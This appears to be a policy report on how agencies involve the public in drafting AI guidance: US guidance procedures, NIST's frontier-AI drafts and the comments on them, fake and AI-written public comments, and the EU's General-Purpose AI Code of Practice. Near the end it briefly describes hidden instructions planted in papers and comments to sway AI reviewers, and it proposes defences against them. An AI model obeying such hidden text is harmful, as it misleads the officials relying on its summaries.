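The Administrative Conference's Recommendation 2017-5 covers policy statements, and its Recommendation 2019-1 covers interpretive rules. Under both, an agency should give people a fair opportunity to argue for changes to a document, and should consider whether to involve the public before adopting one. It can hold meetings or webinars, use an advisory committee, or invite written comments, with or without responding to them. The agency should weigh how much useful information a wider process would bring against how much it would delay other work.

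A wide call for comments might add little to a test protocol, since a few laboratories may hold most of the relevant information, but it is more useful for a capability threshold, where that information is spread more widely.

For drafts that are never finalized, the Administrative Conference also recommended that an agency either make clear which ones reflect its current thinking or set a date on which each draft will automatically take effect or lapse. An expiry date seems better for AI, where a two-year-old draft may describe tests that nobody uses any more. Agencies can ignore these recommendations, however.

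The 2007 bulletin is worded more like an order. Executive agencies, though not independent ones, must publish a draft of any "economically significant" guidance, invite comments and post a response to them. Guidance is economically significant if it is likely to have an annual effect of $100 million or more, or to materially harm the economy or a sector of it. For other "significant" guidance, agencies must give the public a way to comment but need not respond.

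The economic test fits frontier AI badly. Under the bulletin, guidance that could materially harm public safety counts as significant, but only an economic effect triggers the compulsory comment period. If advice on testing cost five developers $5 million a year each, the total of $25 million would be well below the cutoff. Guidance that set a lax safety threshold would cost developers nothing, so it might fall below the cutoff too. An agency could still decide that a possible catastrophe is an economic effect, but that decision would be its own, and the bulletin gives nobody a right to sue over it.

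The bulletin's present status is unclear, but the White House seems never to have withdrawn it. President Obama rescinded a companion order in 2009, yet the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* still lists the bulletin and calls it useful, and the Administrative Conference's 2024 draft refers agencies to the procedures they adopted under it. However, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, an advocacy paper from a think tank that wants tighter limits on agencies, calls the bulletin "essentially ignored". President Trump issued a new order in 2019 that led 32 departments and agencies to write regulations on guidance. President Biden revoked that order on his first day in office.

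The FDA's procedure has lasted longer, probably because Congress wrote its main elements into a statute in 1997. The agency's regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, and complex or highly controversial subjects. The FDA normally publishes this guidance as a draft and takes comments before finishing it. Level 2 covers existing practice and minor changes, and the FDA can issue this guidance at once and take comments afterwards. The regulation also forbids the agency to announce new expectations to a broad audience through informal channels such as speeches. This addresses the worry that officials will avoid a demanding procedure by making announcements informally.

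Even under this regulation, the FDA can issue Level 1 guidance without prior public comment when it decides that asking first is not feasible or appropriate. According to APC's *FDA wants to issue guidance docs without public comment* (2024), a protest by a trade group for compounding pharmacists, the agency was considering doing so more often. The FDA did invite comments on that plan and received more than 30 sets in 60 days.

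The two levels would give DIGIT a ready-made way to separate its filing dates from the more important questions that the RAISE Act leaves to it. But Parrillo warned that if guidance with a comment period comes to look as legitimate as a rule, agencies may stop making rules, and outsiders would lose both the agency's duty to answer their comments and the access to courts that come with rules.

### A lending rule and its calendar

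New York's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent, recently took the slower route of binding regulation for buy-now-pay-later lending, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. The state enacted a law on this lending in May 2025, but the law takes effect only 180 days after the department adopts a regulation. The state's administrative procedure act applies here instead of section 553. It also requires notice and comment for binding rules and exempts purely explanatory guidance.

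According to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026), NYDFS issued a request for information in July 2025, an informal draft in February 2026, and a formal proposal on 15 July. People had ten days to comment on the draft (23 February to 5 March) and 61 days to comment on the proposal, until 14 September.

A Steptoe analysis republished by Mondaq (2026) lists the main changes between the draft and the proposal. One would help borrowers by requiring lenders to send notice of a due date at least seven days ahead before treating a payment as late. The department also excluded mortgages and let lenders omit most loans with no balance from periodic statements. The informal round gave people a revised text to comment on while it could still change, although comparing the two versions does not show who asked for which change. Industry had a head start on that round.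 In American Banker's *New York's BNPL regs take shape amid a CFPB vacuum*, the head of a financial-technology association said that his group had had "numerous conversations" with the department before the draft appeared.

The table applies the same intervals to an AI testing standard begun in January 2027. The adoption date for the lending rule is an assumption, and the date it takes effect depends on that assumption.

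| Step | Lending rule | AI standard at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Informal draft | February 2026 | August 2027 |
| Formal proposal | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| Comments close | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Adoption (assumed) | December 2026 | June 2028 |
| In force | May 2027 | November 2028 |

Twenty-two months is too long for a test protocol, given how fast developers replace their models, but public comment took up little of that time. Excluding the request for information, the comment periods on the lending rule took 71 days out of about 14 months. The agency spent the rest drafting, reviewing the rule internally and reading comments. The final six months come from the lending statute. An AI agency that needed to move faster could skip the two optional early steps. If it took three months to draft the rule, two to collect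 comments and three to answer them, it would have a binding rule in eight months. Guidance with a 30-day comment period might take four months.

The federal government's handling of buy-now-pay-later loans shows that protections adopted quickly may not last. In May 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an interpretive rule that treated some of these loans as credit cards. It later withdrew the rule, according to Steptoe's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026), leaving borrowers who had relied on it without a more durable protection.

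For frontier AI, this favours using a binding rule for lasting choices, such as the duty to test and the amount of risk that should stop a release. The test protocol can go into guidance, with a short comment period and an expiry date. If a new danger appears suddenly, the agency can issue the guidance first and take comments immediately afterwards.

| Legal form | Right to comment beforehand | Duty to answer | Court review | Speed |
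|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal binding rule | Yes, for anyone, unless an exemption applies | Significant comments, plus a statement of basis and purpose | Available | Often more than a year |
| Federal guidance with no added procedure | None | None | Difficult, unless the agency treats it as binding | Days to months |
| Economically significant guidance under the 2007 bulletin | Yes, with exemptions | A published response | The bulletin adds no right to sue | Months |
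| FDA Level 1 guidance | Usually, on a draft | Must consider comments; need not answer each one | Difficult, as for other guidance | Months to years; some drafts never finish |
| FDA Level 2 guidance | None; comments come afterwards | Must consider comments; need not answer each one | Difficult, as for other guidance | Quick |
| New York binding rule | Yes, usually at least 60 days | A published assessment of the comments | Available in state courts | About eight months at best; nearly two years at the lending rule's pace |
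| DIGIT guidance | None in the RAISE Act | None in the RAISE Act | Probably difficult | Weeks to months |

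## Asking for information and comment on draft guidance

If an agency wants comments on guidance and the law does not require them, it can design the process itself. A full process consists of a request for information, workshops, a first public draft, a comment period, a published summary of the comments, a second draft and a final text. Agencies often skip some of these steps, and how they run the rest affects who can respond.

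NIST is a useful example because it has published a series of drafts and requests on frontier AI since 2024. It is not a regulator, and its guidelines are voluntary. But California requires large developers to describe how they use national standards, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) argues that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard to judge reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers to copy it into their own requirements.

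Anyone looking for old drafts from the NIST centre that does most of this work needs to search under three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

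### Before there is a draft

In a request for information, an agency asks questions before it starts drafting guidance. Outsiders can then influence what the guidance will cover, which is much harder once a draft exists. However, this step adds delay, and open questions are hard to answer. Many people who could spot a mistake in a draft would have little to say if asked what it should cover.

The centre published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and accepted answers for 60 days. AI agents are systems that can take actions by themselves, such as sending emails or changing files, and attackers can sometimes hijack them. The request contained 24 questions under five headings. The centre marked nine questions as priorities for people with little time, a practice other agencies could easily copy.

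Its choice of those nine questions was less helpful. None came from the last heading, which included the two that an outsider could most easily answer: how other countries deal with the problem, and what could be learned from fields outside AI and cybersecurity. A hospital safety officer might know a great deal about how staff report near misses, but if she followed the shortlist, she would be answering questions about the maturity of technical controls in research and in practice.

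The centre also said that it particularly wanted to hear from agent developers, deployers and computer security researchers, and it excluded comments on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. A narrow scope helps officials get answers they can use, without having to read hundreds of letters about something else. But the agency could add a short second list of questions for people who will live with the results. It might ask the safety officer, "If an AI agent wrongly cancelled patients' appointments, who would notice, and how soon?"

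Unlike written comments, workshops let officials ask follow-up questions and hear experts disagree with each other. They also favour people who can take a day off work. Participants can affect a document's basic approach if the agency holds the workshop before drafting, while a workshop held after the draft is out gives them specific text to criticise. NIST held a workshop on a draft document about AI and cybersecurity on 14 January 2026, which gave participants 16 days to use what they learned in written comments before the 30 January deadline.

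### Publishing the draft and taking comments

A draft needs a short, plain-language summary if the agency wants comments from people outside the field. A 2023 federal law requires a summary of up to 100 words for every proposed binding rule, but not for guidance. The most useful summary would list the choices still open and what would follow from each. Writing it takes staff time. Officials can also slant it towards the answer they prefer, so they should always publish the full text alongside it.

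The comment period should be long enough for the slowest group the agency wants to hear from. A developer with policy staff can answer in two weeks, but a coalition of charities has to circulate a letter and get every member's approval. In May 2024, a notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave people 26 days to comment on four NIST drafts on AI, or less than a week for each. NIST has since tended to allow about 60 days. A shorter period is reasonable for a small correction to a test protocol, especially if the agency will revise the text again within a year.

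When comment periods overlap, 60 days leaves less time for each response. In early 2026, answers to questions about agent security were due on 9 March and comments on a draft about benchmarks on 31 March. Comments on a concept paper about identifying AI agents were due on 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. A group with one technical adviser would have had to choose among them. Agencies could reduce the problem at almost no cost by publishing a calendar of coming drafts.

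Officials must also decide whether to publish the comments they receive. For the agent request, the centre required people to submit through the government's regulations website and said it would post relevant comments unredacted, so outsiders could check a developer's claims and answer them, at least informally. For the benchmark draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it accepted emailed comments in any form, including notes on the draft, and said it did not plan to publish them. Email is easier for small groups, and companies may be franker in private. But the public had no routine access to the emails, and companies had no firm promise of secrecy because the centre warned that the emails might still be subject to public disclosure. It would be better to accept emails, post them, and let people put confidential evidence in a separate annex.

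None of this helps people who never hear about the draft. Yackee (2021), in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*, wrote that few Americans realise guidance exists, and fewer know how to take part in writing it. She recommended using technology to alert people when agencies issue or withdraw guidance, but alerts mainly help those who already know to sign up. For a draft on biological or cyber risk, an official could spend perhaps two days calling ten hospital associations, nurses' unions and local emergency planners, explaining the open questions and offering to take their answers by phone.

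Yackee also recommended that agencies take comments on major guidance immediately after issuing it. This lets agencies issue guidance quickly, which suits an emergency. But by then officials have committed themselves and companies have begun spending money to comply, so both have reasons to resist a change.

### What happened to AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 went through more of these steps than most documents. It advises developers on how to find and reduce the risk that someone will deliberately use a powerful model to cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In the first round, the institute released the draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

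The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society sent feedback, but does not give a number for each group. It lists the main changes without saying who asked for them, though some can be matched, with varying confidence, to what commenters wanted.

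The clearest match concerns timing. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS asked the institute to reorganise the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed greater detail on timelines across the AI lifecycle in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), and said that this and several other changes agreed with its earlier feedback.

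The institute also revised the text so that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, could apply it proportionately. SIIA, a software trade association, had complained that the first draft treated all the models it covered alike. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

SIIA had also asked for technical guidance where it existed, and for practices without such guidance to be labeled "aspirational". The second draft added an appendix on existing ways to measure misuse risk, which meets the first request. It also added two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. These are harder to credit to commenters because the official notice, copied by FR Tracker, mentions them separately from the changes based on comments.

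These matches show that the institute considered the comments, but they are weak evidence of any one commenter's influence. Several people may have asked for the same thing, the staff may already have planned it, and advocacy groups like to report success to their members. The institute could have resolved most of this uncertainty with a table listing each main request, whether it accepted the request, and why, which would have been a modest amount of work for about 70 submissions.

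The second round closed on 15 March 2025. It drew comments from outside the companies that would follow the guidelines, including from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), whose researchers work on epidemics and biological threats, and CDT (2025), a civil liberties organisation.

No final version seems to have followed. The centre's agent request of January 2026 still cited AI 800-1 as a second public draft. The most likely reason is that the institute had written the document in response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. NIST can finish such work quickly. It made three of the four drafts in the May 2024 notice final by 26 July, less than eight weeks after comments closed.

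The centre has not publicly answered the people who commented in 2025, but it still refers to the draft. Its 2026 request described AI 800-1 as providing guidelines for developers. Companies similarly treat the FDA's unfinished drafts as a sign of what the agency wants. An expiry date would have forced a decision on whether to finish the draft or drop it.

### The drafts of 2026

The centre did publish a summary of the responses on agent security, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), in May, ten weeks after the deadline. According to the summary, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They also agreed that ordinary cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting, and they wanted the government to help with implementation guidance, information-sharing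 and standards.

At least one of their complaints may have had an effect. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident did not fit an agent that has permission to be on a system and then causes harm. In October, NIST and its partner agencies based their incident advice on a new definition that covers an agent's uninstructed actions. The agencies may well have reached that definition without the letters, since it is hard to write about such incidents using the old ones.

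In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST sought comments on a general method for testing AI systems. Then on 24 November the centre opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. Of the drafts, this one comes closest to the question of how much danger is acceptable.

| Document | Comments accepted | Length | What is known of the response |
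|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, first draft (misuse risk) | 26 July to 9 September 2024 | 45 days | More than 70 experts; a second draft followed |
| AI 800-1, second draft | 15 January to 15 March 2025 | 59 days | Included public health and civil liberties groups; still a draft in January 2026 |
| Request on agent security | 8 January to 9 March 2026 | 60 days | Over 80 substantive comments; summary published in May |
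| AI 800-2, first draft (benchmarks) | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 days | Total not published; known letters include one from 18 civil society groups |
| AI 200-2, first draft (testing method) | 7 August to 6 October 2026 | 60 days | NIST said it might release the comments |
| Draft on uplift | From 24 November 2026 | Not given here | Too recent to judge |

Specialists are the right people to ask how to run an uplift trial, but the centre could also ask everyone else, "If a model doubled the number of novices who could complete a dangerous laboratory step, what would you want to happen before its release?" The answers would help whoever later has to use the test protocol to set a threshold, though they would not belong in the protocol itself.

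### Who comments on technical drafts

Most of the people who answer a technical request work for companies or their trade associations. Wallsten and Oh Lam list about 70 organisations that answered the agent request, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and JPMorgan Chase. Around five are university groups, and one is a state regulator, California's privacy agency. The list has no patients' group, trade union or consumer organisation. A technology think tank selected the entries and may have left some such groups out, but there were plainly few of them.

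Filers most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one, and trade associations wanted the result to be voluntary and non-prescriptive. An official who counted the letters would have found strong support for light guidance among the organisations that would have to follow it and almost nothing from anyone else, though the filers may be right.

Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think this amounts to capture. The filers sell different things, such as models, identity checks and monitoring tools, and no single firm could dictate the framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more that NIST will pick one company's design for identifying agents, giving that company a lasting advantage. Only one filer, an association of app developers, directly warned that a standard built around very large companies could shut out small ones.

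This is a good argument about competition between firms, but it is less reassuring for the public, because competing firms can still share an interest in cheaper tests. Rival airlines that disagree about which airport should get a new runway would still agree that passengers don't need more compensation for delays.

Groups outside the industry comment on technical drafts when they see a connection with their own work. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined 17 others in a letter on the benchmark draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the attempt to make AI evaluations more valid and reproducible. The coalition wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements and benchmarks to be designed for particular fields such as housing and lending. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI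 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers offered their own findings on the reliability of AI agents.

The two letters call for different responses. The Princeton comment gives the drafters evidence for a better protocol, which they can use or explain why it is wrong. The coalition was partly asking NIST to write a different document. Officials can easily dismiss such a request as out of scope. Sometimes it is, but they should then say who will deal with it.

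How many people comment depends heavily on what an agency asks. When the White House asked in February 2025 what a national AI plan should contain, it received more than 10,000 comments. Almost anyone could have an opinion on that, but commenting on AI 800-1 requires reading a long technical document first. A small response to a technical draft is therefore weak evidence that few people care about the risk.

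### Mass and false comments

A very large response can include many fake comments. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

Both sides submitted false comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal. It had hired marketing firms to collect supporters' names, but most of the firms made up people's consent. A 19-year-old college student submitted over 7.7 million comments against repeal, using software to invent the names and addresses. Overall, false comments outnumbered genuine ones by more than four to one.

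The Administrative Conference responded in 2021 with Recommendation 2021-1, which distinguishes three types of comments that people tend to confuse. Mass comments arrive in large numbers, often as identical letters from an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not send them. The Conference suggested that agencies use software to find duplicates, consider posting a single copy of identical letters with the number received, and give people a way to have comments falsely submitted in their name removed or made anonymous.

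The distinction matters because a mass campaign can be honest. If 5,000 nurses send the same letter about hospital computers, it's worth knowing that 5,000 nurses agree with it. The letters still aren't a vote, since nobody asked the nurses who disagree. When officials are writing a test protocol, the 5,000 letters contain one argument, which they need to answer once.

False comments do the most harm when an agency treats the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, as it might be tempted to do when setting a threshold. Even honest comments come only from people who chose to write, so an agency cannot count them to learn what most people would accept. To find that out, it should use a survey or a citizens' panel.

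NIST's drafts on frontier AI have not attracted anything like this. The highest comment number in Wallsten and Oh Lam's list for the agent request is 532, but they count over 80 comments as substantive. This suggests that hundreds of submissions were brief, repetitive or off the subject. Such submissions are an ordinary nuisance, and nothing published indicates that these were fake.

### Comments written and read by AI

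The student in the net neutrality case submitted identical letters and used software only to invent the names. Identical wording is the easiest way to spot such a campaign, but language models can now word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a much weaker model than today's to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People he asked to tell them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments.

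In a more recent case, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments in 2025 against rules meant to cut the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had used a platform that advertises AI-powered campaigning. When staff contacted a small number of the people named on the comments, some said they had not written to the agency. Too few people replied to show how many of the comments were false, and the board members may have had other reasons for their votes.

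Agencies should not respond to this by rejecting every comment that a machine helped to write. A patients' group with no technical staff can now ask a model to explain a 50-page draft and turn its members' experience into a clear comment, which makes it easier for such groups to take part. Software for detecting AI text is also unreliable, and an honest person whose comment was wrongly flagged would have good reason to be angry.

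Officials do better to check whether comments come from real people or organisations, and they need only check a sample. If 10,000 comments arrive, staff can choose 200 at random and contact the people named on them. If 30 deny writing, about 15% of the total may be false. Some people won't reply, so the true figure could be well above or below that, but the agency will know whether the problem is small or large. It should publish the result with its summary of the comments.

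Agencies have started to use AI to read public comments. In its August 2026 notice on the testing method, NIST said that its staff might use AI to help summarise or analyse comments, and that it would not use commenters' data to train models. It did not promise that a person would also read each comment.

Dockets on frontier AI are small enough that an agency has little reason not to promise that a person will read every comment. Eighty comments at half an hour each take 40 hours, or one working week for one person. Ten thousand would take 5,000 hours, and at that volume it is sensible to use a model to group similar letters. But the model may file an unusual comment under "general concerns" when that comment points out a serious flaw in the protocol. If 20 of the 10,000 comments are of that kind and the model correctly picks out 95% of them, officials should still expect to miss one.

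Commenters might also try to manipulate the software. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable opinion. A company or campaigner could hide a similar line in a comment. An agency that uses AI to sort comments should therefore convert the files to plain visible text first and have staff read a random sample of whatever the model set aside. It should also publish the categories it used, so that people can see where their comment went and object if it was misfiled.

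## Drafting with outsiders in working groups

In a comment round, outsiders react to a text that officials have already written. The European Union tried to involve them more closely when it drew up its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts wrote three drafts before the final version, and nearly 1,000 participants could follow and criticise the text.

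The code explains how companies can meet duties that the EU's AI Act states only in general terms. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every "provider" of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. That chapter is the closest European counterpart to the frontier AI frameworks that New York and California require, but unlike those frameworks, outsiders had a chance to debate it before it was final.

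### What Article 56 offers

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The office may invite national authorities and all providers of these models to take part in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process".

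The article does not explain how supporting a process differs from taking part in it. The European Commission's *Recital 116*, an explanatory passage, adds that codes should take account of diverse perspectives, but says only that providers "could be invited". This wording gives nobody a right to take part, so the AI Office could lawfully have written the code with a dozen companies and asked everyone else only for written comments.

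The code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, at least until the European standards bodies finish their harmonised standards. Those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

### Who wrote and who commented

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a consultation at the same time, which received more than 430 responses. According to Akin Gump's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office extended the deadline to 18 September to allow more responses. All eligible applicants could join the plenary, which first met online on 30 September.

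One of the plenary's four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs from among the independent experts who had put themselves forward. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine of them on its cover, including Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that proposed a standing process for writing frontier AI standards.

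The European Commission's official account of the procedure, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the same cycle for each draft. The working groups met online, the chairs held a separate workshop for model providers, and participants could comment in the meeting or in writing within two weeks. For the first draft, the Commission asked participants to rate each section, measure and sub-measure by noon on 28 November in its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The last round was slightly longer, from 11 to 30 March 2025.

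The chairs decided what went into each draft, so despite the name "working group", most participants were consulted repeatedly and never drafted jointly. Repeated consultation was still useful because someone who lost an argument in November could read the December draft and try again, which a single comment period doesn't allow.

A participant whose comment had made no difference could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet considered it. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily permanent, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". If the chairs had marked each measure as settled, open or not yet considered, participants would have known where to spend the next two weeks.

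The process took a little over nine months from the first plenary, although the Act allowed only seven. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the final text came out three weeks before the legal duties took effect. Nine months is still quick for four versions of a long technical document, and much of the criticism below concerns what participants gave up for that speed.

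### One dispute, draft by draft

The participants argued hardest over copyright and over which risks a provider must look for. The dispute over risks matters more for safety standards. If large-scale discrimination is on the compulsory list, a company must check, for example, whether its model would mark down job applicants from one ethnic group when thousands of employers use it. The company can decide it doesn't need to check if discrimination is on an optional list.

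The first draft, published by the European Commission in November 2024, named the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights among the texts every measure should respect. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the second draft divided the risks into two tiers. Providers had to assess the upper tier, which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Other risks to fundamental rights, along with risks to democracy and the environment, were only for consideration.

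In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional tier as well. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent were in the same appendix. A provider now had to examine these risks only if it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

Sixteen organisations and individuals protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the responsible Commissioner. They argued that the change turned an investigation into a choice by the company under investigation. They said it would also weaken outside assessments, since assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, sent a separate protest.

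The letter sets out three reasons that people had given for the third draft, and answers each.

The chairs' first reason was convenience, since many companies already had safety frameworks and a code built on them would be easy to follow. The letter replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights or child abuse imagery. That answer seems decisive, because a gap in company practice is a poor reason for leaving the same gap in a public standard.

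The second reason was that these harms arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. For example, a bank that builds a lending tool on someone else's model may cause discrimination through its own choice of data. This argument has some merit, but the signatories pointed out that training and fine-tuning can also create the bias, and that the Act expects model providers to deal with systemic risks even when others have duties too.

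The third reason was a legal reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk has to result from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker software can already produce fake nude pictures, so that harm would not qualify, however bad it is. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. Both sides relied on the same definition, and 13 experts with a deadline had to choose between them, though neither the chairs' technical knowledge nor the companies' could settle what the legislature had meant.

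Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for large-scale discrimination to be moved to the optional risks. This is better evidence of influence than anything known about NIST's AI 800-1, because the request was specific and the chairs then did exactly what the companies asked. It is still not proof, since the chairs had a legal argument for the change that they might have accepted without any lobbying. Not every company liked the result. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected to the third draft's list of selected risks in its comment *EU AI Act*, as it had to the first draft's.

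The final text is a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), fundamental rights appear in the main appendix on types of risk, from which each provider must compile its list of risks.

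| Version | Date | Place of fundamental-rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | The Charter of Fundamental Rights is among the drafting principles |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination compulsory; other rights risks optional |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Discrimination optional too, as are child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
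| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Providers must consider rights risks when identifying systemic risks, but rights are not among the four risks they always assess |

The protesters recovered part of what they had lost. A company must now consider risks to fundamental rights at the start of its analysis, but it still makes the first judgement on whether its own model poses them. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* welcomed the final version's explicit mention of democratic processes but found it too vague to guide anyone.

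Outsiders can't say with confidence who brought about the improvement. The civil society letter and the parliamentarians' letter asked for much the same thing at about the same time, and individual comments arrived by 30 March. The chairs then worked on the final version in private for more than three months. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that during this period the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and showed them the latest text. Their article is an opinion piece and does not document the meetings, although Nemitz had been a director at the Commission. If they are right, most participants didn't know about the most important round of comments.

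The EU's legislature later legislated on part of this subject. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending regulation bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people, and gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use. It does not require providers to assess their underlying models for the risk, but the law, rather than a voluntary document, now determines whether such systems are acceptable.

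### Counting heads and counting meetings

Both sides in the dispute over balance cited figures. The European Partnership for Democracy complained that only 11% of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry. In an article for IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess of the law firm Wilson Sonsini complained that model providers made up only about 4%.

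These figures are compatible because "industry" includes trade associations and the many firms that build products on other companies' models, and only a small part of it develops the models. Out of 1,000 participants, about 110 would be from civil society and a little under 500 from industry, including 40 from providers.

The lawyers Padova and Thess thought that providers deserved a larger role because the code is addressed to providers, who understand the technology and are mentioned separately in Article 56. They also worried that the chairs were mostly academics and that treating every view as equal would produce an unworkable code. Google similarly complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

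The argument from expertise is sound but limited. If a measure requires a test that no company can run, the drafters need to hear this from someone who has tried. But the Act's separate mention of providers is weaker support than the article suggests. The Act allows the AI Office to invite them but doesn't specify how much weight their views should have.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked at who had access to the people writing the text. The chairs invited a little over 30 companies to the provider workshops, nearly half of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Civil society groups had asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. One participant said the groups heard at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

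Providers were about 4% of the participants but had four of the five rounds of special workshops, the fourth of which the Commission scheduled for late March 2025. Their share of participants understates their access, because it counts everyone who was allowed to send comments, while the workshops also let providers answer the drafters' questions and correct misunderstandings on the spot. If 1,000 people divide evenly among four working groups, a one-hour meeting allows about 14 seconds per person. A workshop of the same length with 35 companies allows more than a minute and a half per company.

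Most participants had less than 14 seconds to speak. According to the campaigners' sources, participants submitted questions beforehand through the online tool Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, but they could react with emojis. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had received the document to be discussed.

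Small groups also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. A list shared on the first day, which participants could opt out of, would have saved her this work and taken very little effort to provide.

The Commission denied that access was unequal. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the procedure, in which providers attended dedicated workshops as well as the plenary because the code was mainly addressed to them. It would have been more candid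 to defend the extra access on that ground.

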